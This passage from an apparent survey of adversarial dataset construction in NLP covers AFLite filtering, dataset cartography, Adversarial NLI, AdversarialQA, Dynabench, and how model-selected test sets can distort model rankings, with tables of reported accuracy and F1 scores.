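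AFLite did less well in a separate experiment on MultiNLI. Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, trained RoBERTa on 103,000 MultiNLI examples that AFLite had kept. It scored 73.7% on all of HANS, including the entailed pairs, and 60.5% on NLI Diagnostics. Training on all of MultiNLI, which has almost four times as many examples, gave 78.1% and 68.5%. The smaller training set may explain the lower scores, although RoBERTa reached 89.3% and 72.7% when trained on WANLI, a dataset of that size which GPT-3 wrote in imitation of difficult MultiNLI pairs and crowdworkers labeled.

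### Spurious patterns or easy, valid examples

Models may score lower on filtered data because AFLite removed spurious patterns, in which case the new scores are closer to the models' real ability. Or AFLite may have removed valid examples because they were easy and kept ambiguous or mislabeled ones, which would make the new scores too low.

An experiment with artificial data supports the first reading. Le Bras and colleagues arranged points of two classes in concentric circles, which no linear classifier can separate, and gave three quarters of the points extra features that revealed the class. On the set with the clearest separation, a linear classifier scored 83.5% and a more flexible one 97.0%. After AFLite filtered the set, the linear classifier scored 50.7%, about the same as guessing, but the flexible one still scored 90.7%. The filtering had removed most of the planted shortcut and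 left a task that a suitable model could solve.

In real language data, nobody plants the shortcuts, so it is harder to say which deletions were right. One pair that AFLite deleted from SNLI describes a woman preparing to run on a treadmill and then claims that she is preparing to sleep on it, which fits the known link between mentions of sleep and the contradiction label. But AFLite also deleted a valid entailment, the pair "A man in a green apron smiles behind a food stand" and "A man smiles". One pair it kept describes an older gentleman speaking at a podium and then claims that a man is giving a speech. The pair is labelled neutral, but many readers would call it entailment.

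WinoGrande has the same problem. AFLite deleted a question about a monkey who loved playing with balls but ignored blocks "because he found them exciting". Sakaguchi and colleagues consider the match between the positive words "loved" and "exciting" a pattern specific to the dataset. But it is also common sense that animals and people like what excites them, and WinoGrande is supposed to test common sense.

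Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that no amount of filtering avoids this conflict. They give a toy training set of four phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label, but a model can still memorize the four pairs without learning what the words mean. Balancing the pairs as well would prevent this but leave nothing to learn, because the meaning of these phrases lies in the combination of words. As the adversary model improves, it can predict more of what a competent reader would understand.

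Filtering can also undo a safeguard that the question writers built in. WinoGrande's twin questions use nearly the same words but have opposite answers, so a word they share can't favor one answer. AFLite can delete one twin and keep the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues report that about a third of the questions left after filtering have no twin, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts the share at slightly more than half and objects that many of the remaining questions are not Winograd schemas. The paper also reports that a system called UNICORN reached 91.2% on WinoGrande, close to the human score, despite what the paper considers little progress in common sense. According to *WinoWhat* (2025), GPT-4 scored 87.5% with a few solved examples in its prompt.

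Annotator disagreement can explain part of the drop on SNLI. RoBERTa scored 4.5 points above humans on the original data and 15.2 points below them on the filtered data. If disagreement lowers model and human scores equally, it accounts for about 10 of the 30 points RoBERTa lost. Some of the other 20 must come from the selection, since AFLite kept examples that were hard to predict for classifiers using RoBERTa's own representation.

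### Mapping examples by how a model learns them

Swayamdipta and colleagues developed a way to distinguish kinds of difficulty that AFLite's single score combines. In dataset cartography, they train a model in the usual way and record the probability it gives the correct label after each of E passes over the data. For example i, the mean of these probabilities is the confidence μᵢ, and their standard deviation is the variability σᵢ:

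μᵢ = (1 / E) · Σ pₑ(i)

σᵢ = √[(1 / E) · Σ (pₑ(i) − μᵢ)²]

If the probability is 0.9 on each of three passes, the example is easy to learn, with a confidence of 0.9 and a variability of 0. If it is 0.1 each time, the example is hard to learn. With probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, the confidence is 0.5 and the variability about 0.29, and Swayamdipta and colleagues would call the example ambiguous. The term refers to the variation in the model's probabilities and doesn't necessarily mean that people find the example unclear.

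They trained RoBERTa on different thirds of WinoGrande's full training set and tested it on WinoGrande's filtered development set and the original Winograd Schema Challenge. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three seeds.

| Training questions | WinoGrande | Winograd Schema Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79.7 | 86.0 |
| Random third | 73.3 | 85.6 |
| Third with the highest confidence | 69.4 | 83.9 |
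| Third chosen by AFLite | 76.8 | 86.6 |
| Third that was hardest to learn | 77.9 | 87.2 |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7 | 87.6 |

Training on AFLite's selection worked better than training on a random one on both tests, but training on the most ambiguous questions worked better still. Training on the most ambiguous third of QNLI also helped on Jia and Liang's distractor sentences, converted to QNLI's format. RoBERTa then scored 83.9% on them, compared with 81.7% after training on all of QNLI and 78.3% after training on a random third. It had not trained on any distractors, so unlike BiDAF, it can't have learned the patterns in AddSent's distractors.

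Easy examples were also necessary. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa on only ambiguous questions from WinoGrande, and its accuracy dropped to chance when they cut this subset from a quarter of the training set to 17%. The model learned again when they replaced a tenth of the smaller subset with easy questions.

This probably explains why RoBERTa stayed at chance when Sakaguchi and colleagues trained it on the 9,248 filtered questions. Training on a random 10,234 questions from the full training set gave 74.7% on the same test. RoBERTa can probably learn from the difficult questions, but needs either more of them or a few easy ones before it can start, because the filtered questions were only 23% of the full training set, and training on a third selected by AFLite gave 76.8%.

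The hard-to-learn region contains many bad labels. Swayamdipta and colleagues reversed 1% of WinoGrande's labels, saw the model's confidence on those questions fall, and used this to train a detector for wrong labels. It flagged 31 questions in WinoGrande and about 15,000 examples in SNLI. Two of the researchers then relabeled a sample without seeing the official labels. In the SNLI sample, they found that 76% of the flagged examples were mislabeled or too ambiguous to decide, compared with 4% of the others.

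Those figures imply that about 11,400 of the flagged SNLI examples are bad, or 2% of the dataset. AFLite tends to keep such examples because classifiers rarely predict an example's label when that label is wrong. If it kept all of them, they would make up about 12% of the 92,000 examples in the filtered training set.

Cleaning up a dataset afterwards does not reliably fix it. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) used cartography to remove 9.3% of a Russian emotion dataset as suspect, which slightly lowered a classifier's score, from 0.935 to 0.926 out of 1. Some of the removed examples were presumably correct and useful.

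Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, object to filtered training sets for a different reason. They argue that subtle shortcuts survive the filter and become harder to detect, so researchers cannot tell whether a model has learned to resist them. They propose training only on examples that follow a shortcut and testing on examples that contradict it. This lowered accuracy on the contradicting examples by an average of 10 to 32 points compared with training on all the examples, depending on how they identified the shortcuts. Their method brings back the mismatch between training and test data that filtering avoids, but both sets come from the same collection.

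### Filters that see less of the question

AFLite's classifiers usually work from a representation of the whole example, so a correct prediction may come from a shortcut or from genuine understanding. Recent versions of the method give the filter too little information to answer the question properly, which is meant to ensure that the examples it predicts correctly are flawed.

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, used such a filter on TruthfulQA, a test in which a model chooses between a true answer and a common misconception. Their classifier uses only six surface features of an answer, such as its length and the number of negations. They used AUC to measure how well these features separate true from false answers, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC was 0.715 on the original 790 pairs of answers. When they reduced the test to 476 pairs,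 random deletion left the AUC at 0.715, AFLite lowered it to 0.603, and their own filter lowered it to 0.528.

Their filter was bound to do well, because it deletes pairs until this same score is low enough. AFLite was not given the six features but still removed about half of the score's excess over 0.5. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that even the narrower filter may remove some valid questions. TruthfulQA is about misconceptions, so a true answer often has to contain a negation.

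Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, adapted AFLite's loop to questions about images and videos. Their classifiers are not given the images or videos, so any success must come from the text or from general knowledge. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos, they removed 54% of the questions. Before filtering, a trained model scored 12.4 points higher with the video than without it. This gap, which measures how much the score depends on the video, rose to between 14.1 and 14.7 points after filtering but stayed at about 12 after random deletion. Filters that the researchers wrote by hand for each type of question increased it further, to 16.7 points.

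## Adversarial NLI and AdversarialQA: people writing against a model

AFLite can only select from existing examples, so it cannot add new kinds of questions. In model-in-the-loop collection, people write new examples while a model answers them, and the researchers keep the ones it gets wrong. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) distinguish this from adversarial filtering by the feedback writers receive. Filtering applies the model after the examples are written, while model-in-the-loop collection shows writers each answer, which they can use to plan their next attempt.

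The method falls between adversarial test sets and adversarial filtering. Like Jia and Liang, the researchers start with a model trained on ordinary data and look for new examples that it gets wrong. Like the designers of SWAG, they divide what they collect into training and test sets, so they can also see what a model still gets wrong after training on examples from the same collection.

### The three rounds of Adversarial NLI

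Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, collected an inference dataset by having crowdworkers write examples against a model. Each worker received a premise of several sentences and a label, wrote a hypothesis that fit the label, and then saw the probability the model gave to each of the three labels. If the model predicted the assigned label, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. If it predicted a different label, the worker explained what might have caused the error.

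A model can also appear to fail because the writer made a mistake, so other workers checked every hypothesis that had fooled the model. If the first two disagreed, a third broke the tie. A hypothesis could enter the development and test sets only if at least two people agreed with the writer, and writers earned a bonus for each hypothesis that met this condition.

In one example, the passage says that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, while ranged weapons work at a distance. The hypothesis "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat" contradicts this, but the model predicted "entailment". In another example, the passage says that Greg gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing, and the hypothesis says that he gave "some" of it. The official label is contradiction, because "some" usually suggests "not all", although in logic giving all of it also means giving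 some. A third hypothesis says that the horror film *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old. This was true of the 1978 original and its 2004 remake when the worker wrote it in 2019, but the label is now out of date. Such cases seem to be rare. An expert who read 500 development examples from each round considered 3% to 4% of them ambiguous or debatable.

After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new data and had the writers try to fool it. In the second round, they added FEVER, a collection of claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia.

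| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model attacked | BERT-Large | Several copies of RoBERTa | Several copies of RoBERTa |
| Its training data | SNLI, MultiNLI | SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER, round 1 | The same plus round 2 |
| Source of passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and how-to articles |
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
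| Hypotheses confirmed to have fooled the model | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average number of tries | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

In the last two rounds, a program picked one of the RoBERTa copies at random for each attempt, so writers could not rely on the quirks of a single copy. The share of successful hypotheses fell by more than half after the first round and, on Wikipedia passages alone, fell further to 6.9% in the third.

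The training sets also include hypotheses that the model had labeled correctly. Judging by the success rates, only about 6% of the 162,865 training examples are confirmed to have fooled a model, whereas all of the test examples are. The training data therefore match the test data less closely than in SWAG, where the two were split at random. Nie and colleagues found that confirmed examples were much more useful for training than the same number of unconfirmed ones, especially in the later rounds.

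### What training on the collected examples achieved

The next table gives accuracy in percent on each round's test set. The three labels are equally common, so guessing would score about 33%.

| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI, MultiNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| BERT | The same plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 |
| BERT | The same plus all three rounds | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 |
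| RoBERTa | SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER | 54.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| RoBERTa | The same plus round 1 | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 |
| RoBERTa | The same plus rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 |
| RoBERTa | The same plus all three rounds | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |

BERT scored 0% in the first round because the test contains only hypotheses that fooled it. Its third-round scores are more informative, because the writers in that round were trying to fool RoBERTa. Training on the first two rounds raised BERT's third-round score from 28.8% to 33.4%, which is no better than guessing. Adding the third round's own training data raised it to 46.1%. The new kinds of text in the third round may partly explain this, but most of the improvement evidently required training data from the same round.

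More ordinary data would not have had the same effect. Nie and colleagues replaced part of RoBERTa's SNLI and MultiNLI training data with the same number of Adversarial NLI examples. Accuracy on the third round's development set rose from 27.1% to 42.0%, while the scores on SNLI and MultiNLI changed by half a point or less. Similarly, *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) reports a gain of only 0.6 points on Adversarial NLI from 600,000 additional MultiNLI and FEVER pairs.

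It is less clear that the models learned to reason better. Nie and colleagues trained a copy of RoBERTa on all the data but gave it only the hypotheses. It scored 46.3% on the second round and 42.8% on the third, less than three points below the copy that was also given the passages. A hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI had scored no better than guessing on these rounds. The new hypotheses must therefore contain cues to the answer, and most of RoBERTa's gains on the last two rounds could have come from them. Nie and colleagues conclude that these test sets were too hard for the models of the time. Both explanations could be true, since a model that can't work out the relation between the texts may have only the cues to rely on.

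Some of the cues may be habits of individual writers. To check, Nie and colleagues reserved the work of certain crowdworkers for the test sets. When RoBERTa had trained only on ordinary data, it scored 33.7% on these workers' examples and 32.8% on the full test sets. After it trained on all three rounds, it scored 49.7% and 53.7%. BERT and XLNet showed gaps of three to five points after such training. The researchers call the differences negligible, but they appeared only after the models trained on other workers' examples, which suggests that the models had learned something about those workers' style.

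Adding the Adversarial NLI data to RoBERTa's training also raised its score on a test outside the dataset, Naik and colleagues' numerical stress test, from 62.1% to 80.6%. Numbers and quantities played a part in 38% of the first round's development examples and 32% of the second's, so RoBERTa saw many of them in training. But Liu and colleagues' simple rules solve most of the stress test without comparing numbers, so the gain is weak evidence of better arithmetic. RoBERTa's scores on the stress tests with added tautologies hardly changed.

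### Writing questions against BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa

Nie and colleagues changed the model, its training data and the source of the passages between rounds, so it is difficult to tell why later rounds were harder. Bartolo and colleagues changed only the model. They had people write one set of SQuAD-style questions to fool each of three models trained on SQuAD: BiDAF, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large. The three sets are now known together as AdversarialQA.

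A writer read a Wikipedia passage, typed a question and highlighted the answer. The model then answered the question, and the writer won if the F1 score between the two answers was 40% or less. If the writer highlighted "New York" and the model answered "New York City", the F1 would be 80%, so the writer would have to try again. Each of the three sets has 10,000 training, 1,000 development and 1,000 test questions.

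Writers beat BiDAF on 59.4% of attempts, BERT on 47.1% and RoBERTa on 44.0%. Their questions shared shorter runs of words with the passage than SQuAD's do, and more often required paraphrase, comparison or outside knowledge. Stronger models led to questions that were harder for people. Three other workers answered each development and test question, and the researchers removed any that none of them answered as the writer had. These made up 12% of the questions written against BiDAF and 17% of those written against RoBERTa. On the remaining test questions, a randomly chosen worker scored 78.5 F1 on the BiDAF set, 76.9 on the BERT set and 73.7 on the RoBERTa set.

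The researchers then trained RoBERTa on 10,000 questions from each source. The table gives its F1 scores, averaged over ten seeds. For the last two rows, they trained it on the whole SQuAD training set, alone in the first row and combined with all three new sets in the second.

| Training questions | SQuAD | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
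| 10,000 from SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| Written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| Written against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |
| All of SQuAD | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| All of SQuAD and all three sets | 86.9 | 74.1 | 65.1 | 52.7 |

Questions written against BiDAF, by far the weakest of the three models, made the best training data overall. Training on them helped RoBERTa answer the test questions written against it nearly as much as training on questions written against RoBERTa did, and lowered its SQuAD score by less than three points. The stronger the model the questions were written against, the more they lowered the SQuAD score. Adding all of SQuAD's training questions removed this loss.

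A similar pattern appeared on Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries not written to fool a model. RoBERTa scored 62.8 F1 after training on 10,000 SQuAD questions, 66.9 after training on the BiDAF set and 61.6 after training on the RoBERTa set. On DROP, whose writers also wrote questions against a version of BiDAF, training on any of the three adversarial sets instead of SQuAD raised RoBERTa's score by more than 11 points.

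BiDAF did not learn from the questions it had failed. After training on 10,000 of them, it scored 11.6 F1 on the BiDAF set, compared with 15.7 after training on ordinary questions, and its SQuAD score fell by more than 30 points. BERT and RoBERTa did learn from the same 10,000 questions, so the limitation was in BiDAF rather than the questions.

### Scores in 2026

Language models have since improved on both datasets without training on them. In 2021, GPT-3 was barely better than guessing on Adversarial NLI, even with solved examples in its prompt. In *The ROI of Small Examples*, Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026) tested six open-weight models on the third round of Adversarial NLI and on *Beat the AI*. The next table shows results for the three largest. The Adversarial NLI score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. It is close to accuracy when the labels are equally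 common.

| Model | Adversarial NLI round 3, no examples | Best with examples | *Beat the AI*, no examples | Best with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 60.0 | 66.8 | 55.6 | 68.5 |
| Qwen 3, 30 billion | 60.5 | 64.1 | 56.4 | 67.9 |
| Phi-4 | 61.5 | 63.9 | 42.4 | 66.0 |

All three models beat the 44.4% that RoBERTa reached in 2019 after training on more than 160,000 Adversarial NLI examples. They still score below people, who agreed with the writers' labels in the third round about 84% of the time. They are also much weaker than the best models of 2026, so their scores don't show how hard the dataset still is for those models.

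The *Beat the AI* scores partly reflect the form of the answers. A model that answers correctly in a full sentence gets a low F1 score, and it can learn from solved examples that a few copied words are enough. Phi-4 gained almost 24 points from 51 solved examples, and for every model, many short examples worked better than a few long ones. The best results may also be slightly too high, because Perez and colleagues selected them from several prompt lengths.

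### Assigning writers at random

Bartolo and colleagues' results suggest that training on adversarial questions helps with other adversarial questions and may or may not help elsewhere. But their new questions and SQuAD's came from different workers at different times. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) removed this difference with a randomized experiment in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*.

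The study randomly assigned 741 crowdworkers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another ELECTRA, and the third wrote ordinary questions without a model. All three groups used the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. Workers earned 75 cents for writing five questions about a passage. Those facing a model earned another 15 cents for each question that fooled it, so they could double their pay if all five did.

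The researchers also wanted to separate the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of succeeding. For each passage, they put the BERT group's questions that had fooled BERT into a "fooled" training set. They drew the same number at random from all five of the group's questions on that passage for a second set, and took the same number from the ordinary writers for a third. The three sets thus covered the same passages with equal numbers of questions on each, and each set had about 11,300 questions.

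The table gives F1 scores for RoBERTa, averaged over ten runs. The last column is the average over twelve datasets from other sources, including SQuAD, news articles, trivia and biomedical questions.

| Training questions | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa | Twelve outside datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 61.9 | 42.5 | 32.2 | 51.0 |
| Random choice from writers facing BERT | 63.4 | 43.6 | 31.6 | 55.6 |
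| Ordinary writers | 55.0 | 32.1 | 23.4 | 57.5 |

On Bartolo and colleagues' tests, models trained on either adversarial set scored 7 to 12 points higher than models trained on ordinary questions. On the twelve outside datasets, training on ordinary questions worked better. It beat training on the "fooled" set on every one except DROP, which is itself adversarial, and by as much as 12 points on trivia. When the researchers added 23,100 questions from Natural Questions to each training set, the random sample of adversarial writers' questions came within about a point of ordinary questions on average, but the "fooled" set was still more than five points behind.

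Surprisingly, the successful questions made worse training data than a random sample of questions from the same writers. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding. Wrong answers may be another cause. If a writer highlights the wrong words, a model that answers correctly is counted as fooled, so mistakes are likely to collect in the "fooled" set. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions, and the researchers discarded a writer's work only if at least 20% of the checked questions were bad.

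The bonus also changed what people asked about. Each development set has 1,130 questions. From the ordinary set to the set that fooled BERT, questions beginning with "when" fell from 148 to 50, and those beginning with "who" fell from 220 to 159. BERT was probably good at finding dates and names, so writers learned to avoid asking for them. Their questions therefore give a model less training on dates and names, which are common answers in ordinary datasets.

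### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

Kaushik and colleagues ran a single round against fixed models. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) argued that the benefits might take many rounds to appear, because writers have to find new weaknesses once a model has learned from the old ones. To make twenty rounds feasible, they limited the inference task to ten paragraphs from old books and two labels, entailed or not entailed.

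The researchers collected 550 hypotheses per round with each of three methods. Some writers worked without a model, some wrote against a fixed RoBERTa model, and the rest wrote against one that was trained further after every round. At least three other workers labeled each hypothesis, and the researchers kept it only if all three, or at least four out of five, agreed. This left about 7,000 hypotheses per method, or roughly 700 per paragraph.

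The main test was a set of about 1,000 hypotheses on the same ten paragraphs. Wallace and colleagues, along with five other researchers, wrote them without a model, so the test's design did not favor adversarial training data. Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds. After twenty rounds, the model trained on data from the changing opponent scored 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the latter scored about 79%. Data from the unchanging opponent also beat ordinary data, but by a smaller margin.

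The hypotheses written against the changing model were longer and more varied, and they contained fewer clues to the label. A model that saw only the hypothesis scored 69.7% on them, compared with 75.4% on the ordinary ones. Each cost about twice as much, but Wallace and colleagues calculate that they were still better value, because adding more ordinary data soon stopped improving accuracy.

Some of the gain was specific to RoBERTa. The researchers also trained ALBERT, another pretrained model, on each of the three sets. It scored 83.1% with ordinary data and 85.8% with data written against the changing model, so it made 16% fewer errors.

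### Why the two experiments disagree

The choice of test explains much of the disagreement. Wallace and colleagues tested their models on new hypotheses about the paragraphs used in training, while Kaushik and colleagues' outside datasets had different texts and styles of question. When Wallace and colleagues tested their models on HANS and on MultiNLI's mismatched genres, all three kinds of training data gave about the same accuracy, no better than before the extra training. Neither experiment found a general benefit on outside tests, though only Kaushik and colleagues found a clear loss.

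The two studies differed even more in the amount of data per text than in the number of rounds. Kaushik and colleagues had about three questions per passage in each training set, while Wallace and colleagues had 700 hypotheses per paragraph. A few adversarial questions may cover only the oddities that happened to fool a model, while hundreds can also cover the ordinary content. This explanation fits Wallace and colleagues' finding that ordinary data did better at first. Updating the model can't be the whole reason for the gains, because data written against a model that was never updated also helped.

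Two other differences probably helped Wallace and colleagues. They had every label checked, which kept writers' mistakes out of the training data. They also started with a model already trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER, so it did not have to learn ordinary inference from adversarial examples. Kaushik and colleagues' main comparison lacked this advantage, and adding ordinary data reduced the loss there, as it had for Bartolo and colleagues. The experiments also used different tasks, and nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear how much each one matters.

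### Dynabench and tests that change

If writers can keep finding new weaknesses, researchers can keep making new tests. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) proposed doing this continuously through a website, also called Dynabench, where anyone could try to fool a current model and other people checked the results. The new examples would test existing models and help train better ones, which would become the next targets. The platform was released in 2020, according to *Dynaboard* (2021), a Facebook AI blog post.

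Kiela and colleagues argue that fixed tests quickly stop being useful. Models passed the human score on GLUE, a widely used collection of language tasks, within about a year, yet people could still fool them with simple examples. A fixed test can't reveal weaknesses its designers didn't think of, but a person working against the current model can look for them. The researchers also argue that a system's worst-case performance matters more than its average when people's safety may depend on it.

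They discuss several objections:

- Writers trying to fool a model may produce unnatural language. Kiela and colleagues accept this risk and recommend combining adversarial with ordinary data, in both training and testing.
- Models may forget old lessons while writers concentrate on new weaknesses. The researchers would therefore keep the tests from every earlier round.
- The examples may depend too much on the model that the writers faced. For a fourth round of Adversarial NLI, the platform used two models with different designs.
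- An example costs more. Adversarial NLI's cost about $1.00 each to write and check, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI. Kiela and colleagues hope that a test which stays useful for longer will justify the price.

Comparing results over time is harder. Kiela and colleagues point out that machine translation researchers regularly replace their test sets and don't compare scores between years. But they also propose measuring progress by the rate at which people fool a model, which depends on the writers' skill, their pay and the method of counting. They report a rate of 33% for inference, on 170,294 examples. Nearly all of these appear to be the examples from Adversarial NLI's three rounds, for which Nie and colleagues reported 9.5%.

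The platform soon grew beyond adversarial writing. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) added a service of the same name that ran submitted models itself, so researchers no longer had to rely on scores reported by a model's developers. The service also measured speed and memory use, and it could run old models on new tests, which makes some comparisons between rounds possible. *Dynatask* (2022) let other researchers set up their own tasks.

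Facebook later handed Dynabench over to MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs speed tests for AI hardware. By then, the platform had more than 1,800 registered users and 500,000 examples. MLCommons planned to use it for DataPerf, a competition for datasets and methods of improving them, in which entrants don't need to fool a model. Researchers still use the early rounds as fixed tests. The Adversarial NLI and *Beat the AI* questions that Perez and colleagues used in 2026 date from 2019 and 2020 and were written against models no stronger than RoBERTa.

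## Whether tests selected by models rank models fairly

A test that lowers every model's score can still be used to compare models if it ranks them correctly. The ranking is less certain to be correct when one of the models, or a closely related model, was used to select the questions. For example, the test set from the first round of Adversarial NLI contains only hypotheses that had fooled BERT, so RoBERTa would probably have beaten BERT on it even if RoBERTa had been the weaker model.

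### Filtering only the test

When Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI with AFLite, they changed both the training and test data. A model could then score lower because it had learned less or because the test was harder, and either could change how the models ranked. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered only the test data. They trained each model on unfiltered data, then gave the same trained models the full test and every filtered version, so any change in ranking came from the selection of questions.

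Phang and colleagues trained AFLite's classifiers on training examples only, but had them label the test questions too. In each round, AFLite removed every test question that at least 75% of the classifiers labeled correctly. The first round usually removed more than half of the test questions.

The researchers did this for MultiNLI, SNLI and two multiple-choice tests of everyday reasoning, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. They used each of eighteen pretrained models in turn as the adversary and evaluated all eighteen on each filtered test.

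Filtering with stronger adversaries produced harder tests. The models scored between 60.2% and 90.8% on the full MultiNLI test. After filtering with the strongest adversary, a version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, most models still scored far above chance after filtering with the strongest adversaries.

The models' ranking changed with the adversary, especially on MultiNLI and SNLI. On the two multiple-choice tests, stronger models still tended to rank higher, but their exact order varied.

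Models did especially badly on tests filtered by a model with the same pretrained base. Nearly all ranked several places lower on such a test than on the full test, except the weakest, which already ranked too low to fall that far. None ranked higher. The researchers trained the tested copies separately from those used for filtering, so chance effects of a single training run can't explain the drop. Models with the same pretraining apparently tend to make the same mistakes.

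### Bias or noise

Phang and colleagues give two possible explanations for the unstable rankings. The filtered tests may be unfairly hard for some models, or the remaining questions may be so hard that every model is close to guessing and chance determines the order.

On MultiNLI and SNLI, the strongest adversaries pushed the scores of all 18 models to between about 35% and 45%. If 1,000 questions remained, a score of 40% would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, while neighboring models would be only 0.6 points apart on average. Many of them would therefore change places by chance, even on a perfectly fair test.

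Noise probably explains much of the reshuffling on these two datasets, but it doesn't explain why models that share a base with the selecting model are penalized, because noise would sometimes move them up. Adversarial NLI also shows signs of bias. When Phang and colleagues trained their models on SNLI and MultiNLI, most scored at chance on the second and third rounds, but RoBERTa-Large, which the writers had tried to fool in those rounds, scored well below chance.

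Too many of the remaining questions had disputed labels, as in Le Bras and colleagues' filtered SNLI. Five crowdworkers had labeled each question in the MultiNLI and SNLI tests, and at least three had to agree, so the lowest possible agreement is 60%. The table shows the average percentage agreement on the remaining questions.

| Adversary | MultiNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| None (full test) | 88.5 | 88.1 |
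| Smallest model | 87.2 | 85.8 |
| BERT-Large | 79.8 | 77.8 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 75.4 | 75.0 |
| Strongest DeBERTa | 73.2 | 73.2 |

Annotator agreement was about 90% on the questions removed in the first round, whichever model was the adversary. Some of the disputed questions may be mislabeled, and others may be ambiguous or difficult. Whatever the reason, the ranking depends heavily on which models give the majority answer to these questions. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for them and having models predict how people's answers divide.

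Bowman (2021) concludes in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that absolute scores on tests written to fool a model are meaningless as measures of ability. Reasonable people can interpret a sentence differently, so a careful person will sometimes disagree with the majority, and would score 0% on a test made up only of those cases. Bowman treats comparisons between models as a largely separate issue.

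### Why a model's own vote can't help it

Using several adversaries might spread the penalty more evenly, as Phang and colleagues suggest, but it would not remove the surplus of disputed questions. Some newer benchmarks use a panel of models and drop the questions that most of the panel can answer. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, studied how this filtering affects the models on the panel.

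For example, a rule might keep a question only if fewer than half of four models, A, B, C and D, solve it. The table shows when A's result determines whether a question is kept.

| Of B, C and D, how many solve it | If A fails | If A solves it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Kept | Kept |
| One | Kept | Removed |
| Two or three | Removed | Removed |

A's vote affects the selection of only the questions in the middle row. These stay in the test only if A fails them.

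Suppose this panel keeps 100 questions, of which A solves 30, and an outside model, X, then replaces A on the panel. The test loses ten questions that A fails and X solves, and gains five that A solves and X fails. A now solves 35 of 95 questions, so being off the panel raises its score from 30% to 36.8%.

In general, let n be the number of questions kept with A on the panel and s the share that A solves once X has replaced it. If a questions drop out and b come in, A's score changes by

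[a · s + b · (1 − s)] / n

No part of this can be negative, so a model's own vote can never raise its score compared with having an outsider vote in its place, whatever the panel, the threshold or the questions. The proof requires that the same answers be used for voting and scoring.

### How large the penalty is and how far it reaches

Li measured the penalty with stored results from two benchmarks. BigCodeBench has 1,140 programming tasks. Its designers used several criteria to select tasks for a harder version, including that fewer than half of a panel of models had solved the task. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in dozens of subjects. For its successor, MMLU-Pro, the designers removed questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. Li applied these voting rules to random panels of different sizes.

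Panel members lost fewer points in larger panels, where one model's vote decides fewer questions. On BigCodeBench, the average loss fell from 4.07 points with eight models to 0.39 with 96. On MMLU, it fell more slowly, from 6.48 points with eight models to 1.03 with 64.

Li grouped the models into families, such as Llama and Qwen, and measured how much the other panel members from a model's family added to its penalty. On MMLU, they added between 0.25 and 1.26 points. Larger panels reduced the penalty for the model's own vote, but this added penalty did not shrink along with it.

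The penalty also lowered models' scores on answers that weren't used as votes. Each BigCodeBench task has a detailed and a shorter wording. When eight-model panels voted with their answers to the detailed wording, members lost 4.05 points on those answers and 1.24 points on their answers to the shorter wording. The proof doesn't cover this second loss, since a model may solve one wording and fail the other. The second loss occurred because models tend to fail the same tasks in both wordings.

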